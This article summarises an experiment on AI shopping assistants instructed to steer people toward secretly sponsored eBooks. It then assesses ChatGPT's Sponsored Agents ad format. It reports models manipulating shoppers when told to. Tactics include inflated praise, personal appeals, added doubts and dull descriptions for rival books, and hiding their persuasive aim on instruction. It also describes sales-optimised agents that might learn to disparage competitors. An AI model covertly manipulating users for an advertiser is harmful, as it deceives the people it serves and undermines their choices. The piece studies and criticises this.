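The best evidence on paid suggestions comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, priced at $7.40 on average. Some people used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek's v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b.

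The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Someone unaffected by the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

The researchers compared five versions of the shop. The first was a search page with unlabeled sponsored books at the top of the results. In the second, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth added a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label. In the fifth, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

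| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. The detection score is the average of these individual scores.

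Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect by itself. People chose them more often than the 20 percent expected by chance, but the rate wasn't significantly different from that on the search page. Nearly all of the effect came from telling the model to sell. If about 20 in every 100 people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, persuasion changed the choices of roughly 41 of the other 80. The results didn't differ significantly among the five models.

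None of the models did this without being told to. The experiment is evidence of what a shop could get from current models with a short instruction, but it doesn't show that an assistant favours anyone without one. In the neutral chat, the models described sponsored and ordinary books almost the same way.

### How the models persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in the conversations and measured how much more often each one appeared for sponsored books than for the others. When the models were told to persuade and sponsored books weren't labeled, they praised nearly all the sponsored books in glowing terms, 96 percentage points more often than the others. They also tied sponsored books to what the person had said about themselves 65 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, and the difference was 3 points.

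The models also added warnings and doubts to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 points, and were more likely to describe them flatly, by 42 points. Both practices predicted people's choices better than any of the praise did. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

That last result is a correlation, since the models' tactics depended on the conversation. A hesitant shopper might have drawn more warnings from the model and also been easier to persuade. If the result holds up, this kind of advertising will be hard to detect, because an auditor can search for exaggerated praise but can't easily tell a deliberately dull description of a competing book from an ordinary one.

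When the researchers told the models to hide their purpose, the models mostly toned down these tactics. The difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the difference in personal appeals halved. Persuasion weakened, but the secret version still led almost twice as many people to sponsored books as the search page did.

### Why the labels did so little

The label and warning together lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's standard errors imply a range from about a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so labels may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part at different times, in late January and in the second week of February. Still, more than half the people told that the chatbot would promote some books chose one of them.

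Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books had labels but didn't consider the labels when judging the assistant's advice. A label on one book doesn't show that the assistant's warning about a rival book was part of the same sales effort. The models behaved much the same with or without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

In the unlabelled persuasion group, only 22 percent of people reported any bias. On average, 80 percent of the books those people named were sponsored, so the difficulty seems to be in becoming suspicious in the first place. Shoppers who use such assistants for years may get better at that.

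### Whether people wanted the books

After choosing, people could keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had really persuaded people, because those who had merely gone along with the assistant would have taken the money.

This seems too strong. In every version, most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few of them can have cared much which book they picked. A choice like that is easier to redirect than the choice of a car or a pension. The test does give some evidence that persuasion didn't leave people with books they liked less, though it could have missed a small difference.

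The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 1 point in the search page group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so some of them had apparently not understood what the labels meant for the advice they were getting.

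The study covered one kind of product and a single session of about 11 minutes. It may understate what advertisers could achieve, because its sponsored books were chosen at random. A real system would promote books that suited the reader, who would then also have less reason to complain about being steered.

### Where Sponsored Agents fit

ChatGPT's ordinary ads are more like the placement versions of this experiment than the persuasion versions. They are labeled, introduced neutrally and kept outside the answer, and they include no argument against competing products. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that such ads would have a fairly small effect on what people choose. The researchers recommend separating advice from commercial goals in this way, and independently checking the instructions that companies give their models.

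With Sponsored Agents, a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a labelled conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). They can describe what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's own answers. In September, it was testing the format with selected advertisers in the United States.

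A conversation with a company's agent resembles the experiment's labelled persuasion group, with some differences that favour the user. The user has to choose to enter the conversation, and probably expects the agent to praise the company's products, as a shop assistant would. They can also go back to ChatGPT and ask whether what the agent said was true, whereas in the experiment a single assistant was both adviser and seller.

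The risk depends on the agent's instructions and on what OpenAI or the business tunes it to achieve. An agent that only answers questions about tents might help people buy the right one. If a company instead kept whichever version of the agent sold the most, it could end up with one that raises doubts about rival tents, even if nobody had told it to. Advertisers that use OpenAI's measurement tools already send it the purchase records needed for that selection. A fair test would randomly send half of the people who click an ad to the agent and the other half straight to the website, then compare purchases, returns and what people think of the product a month later.
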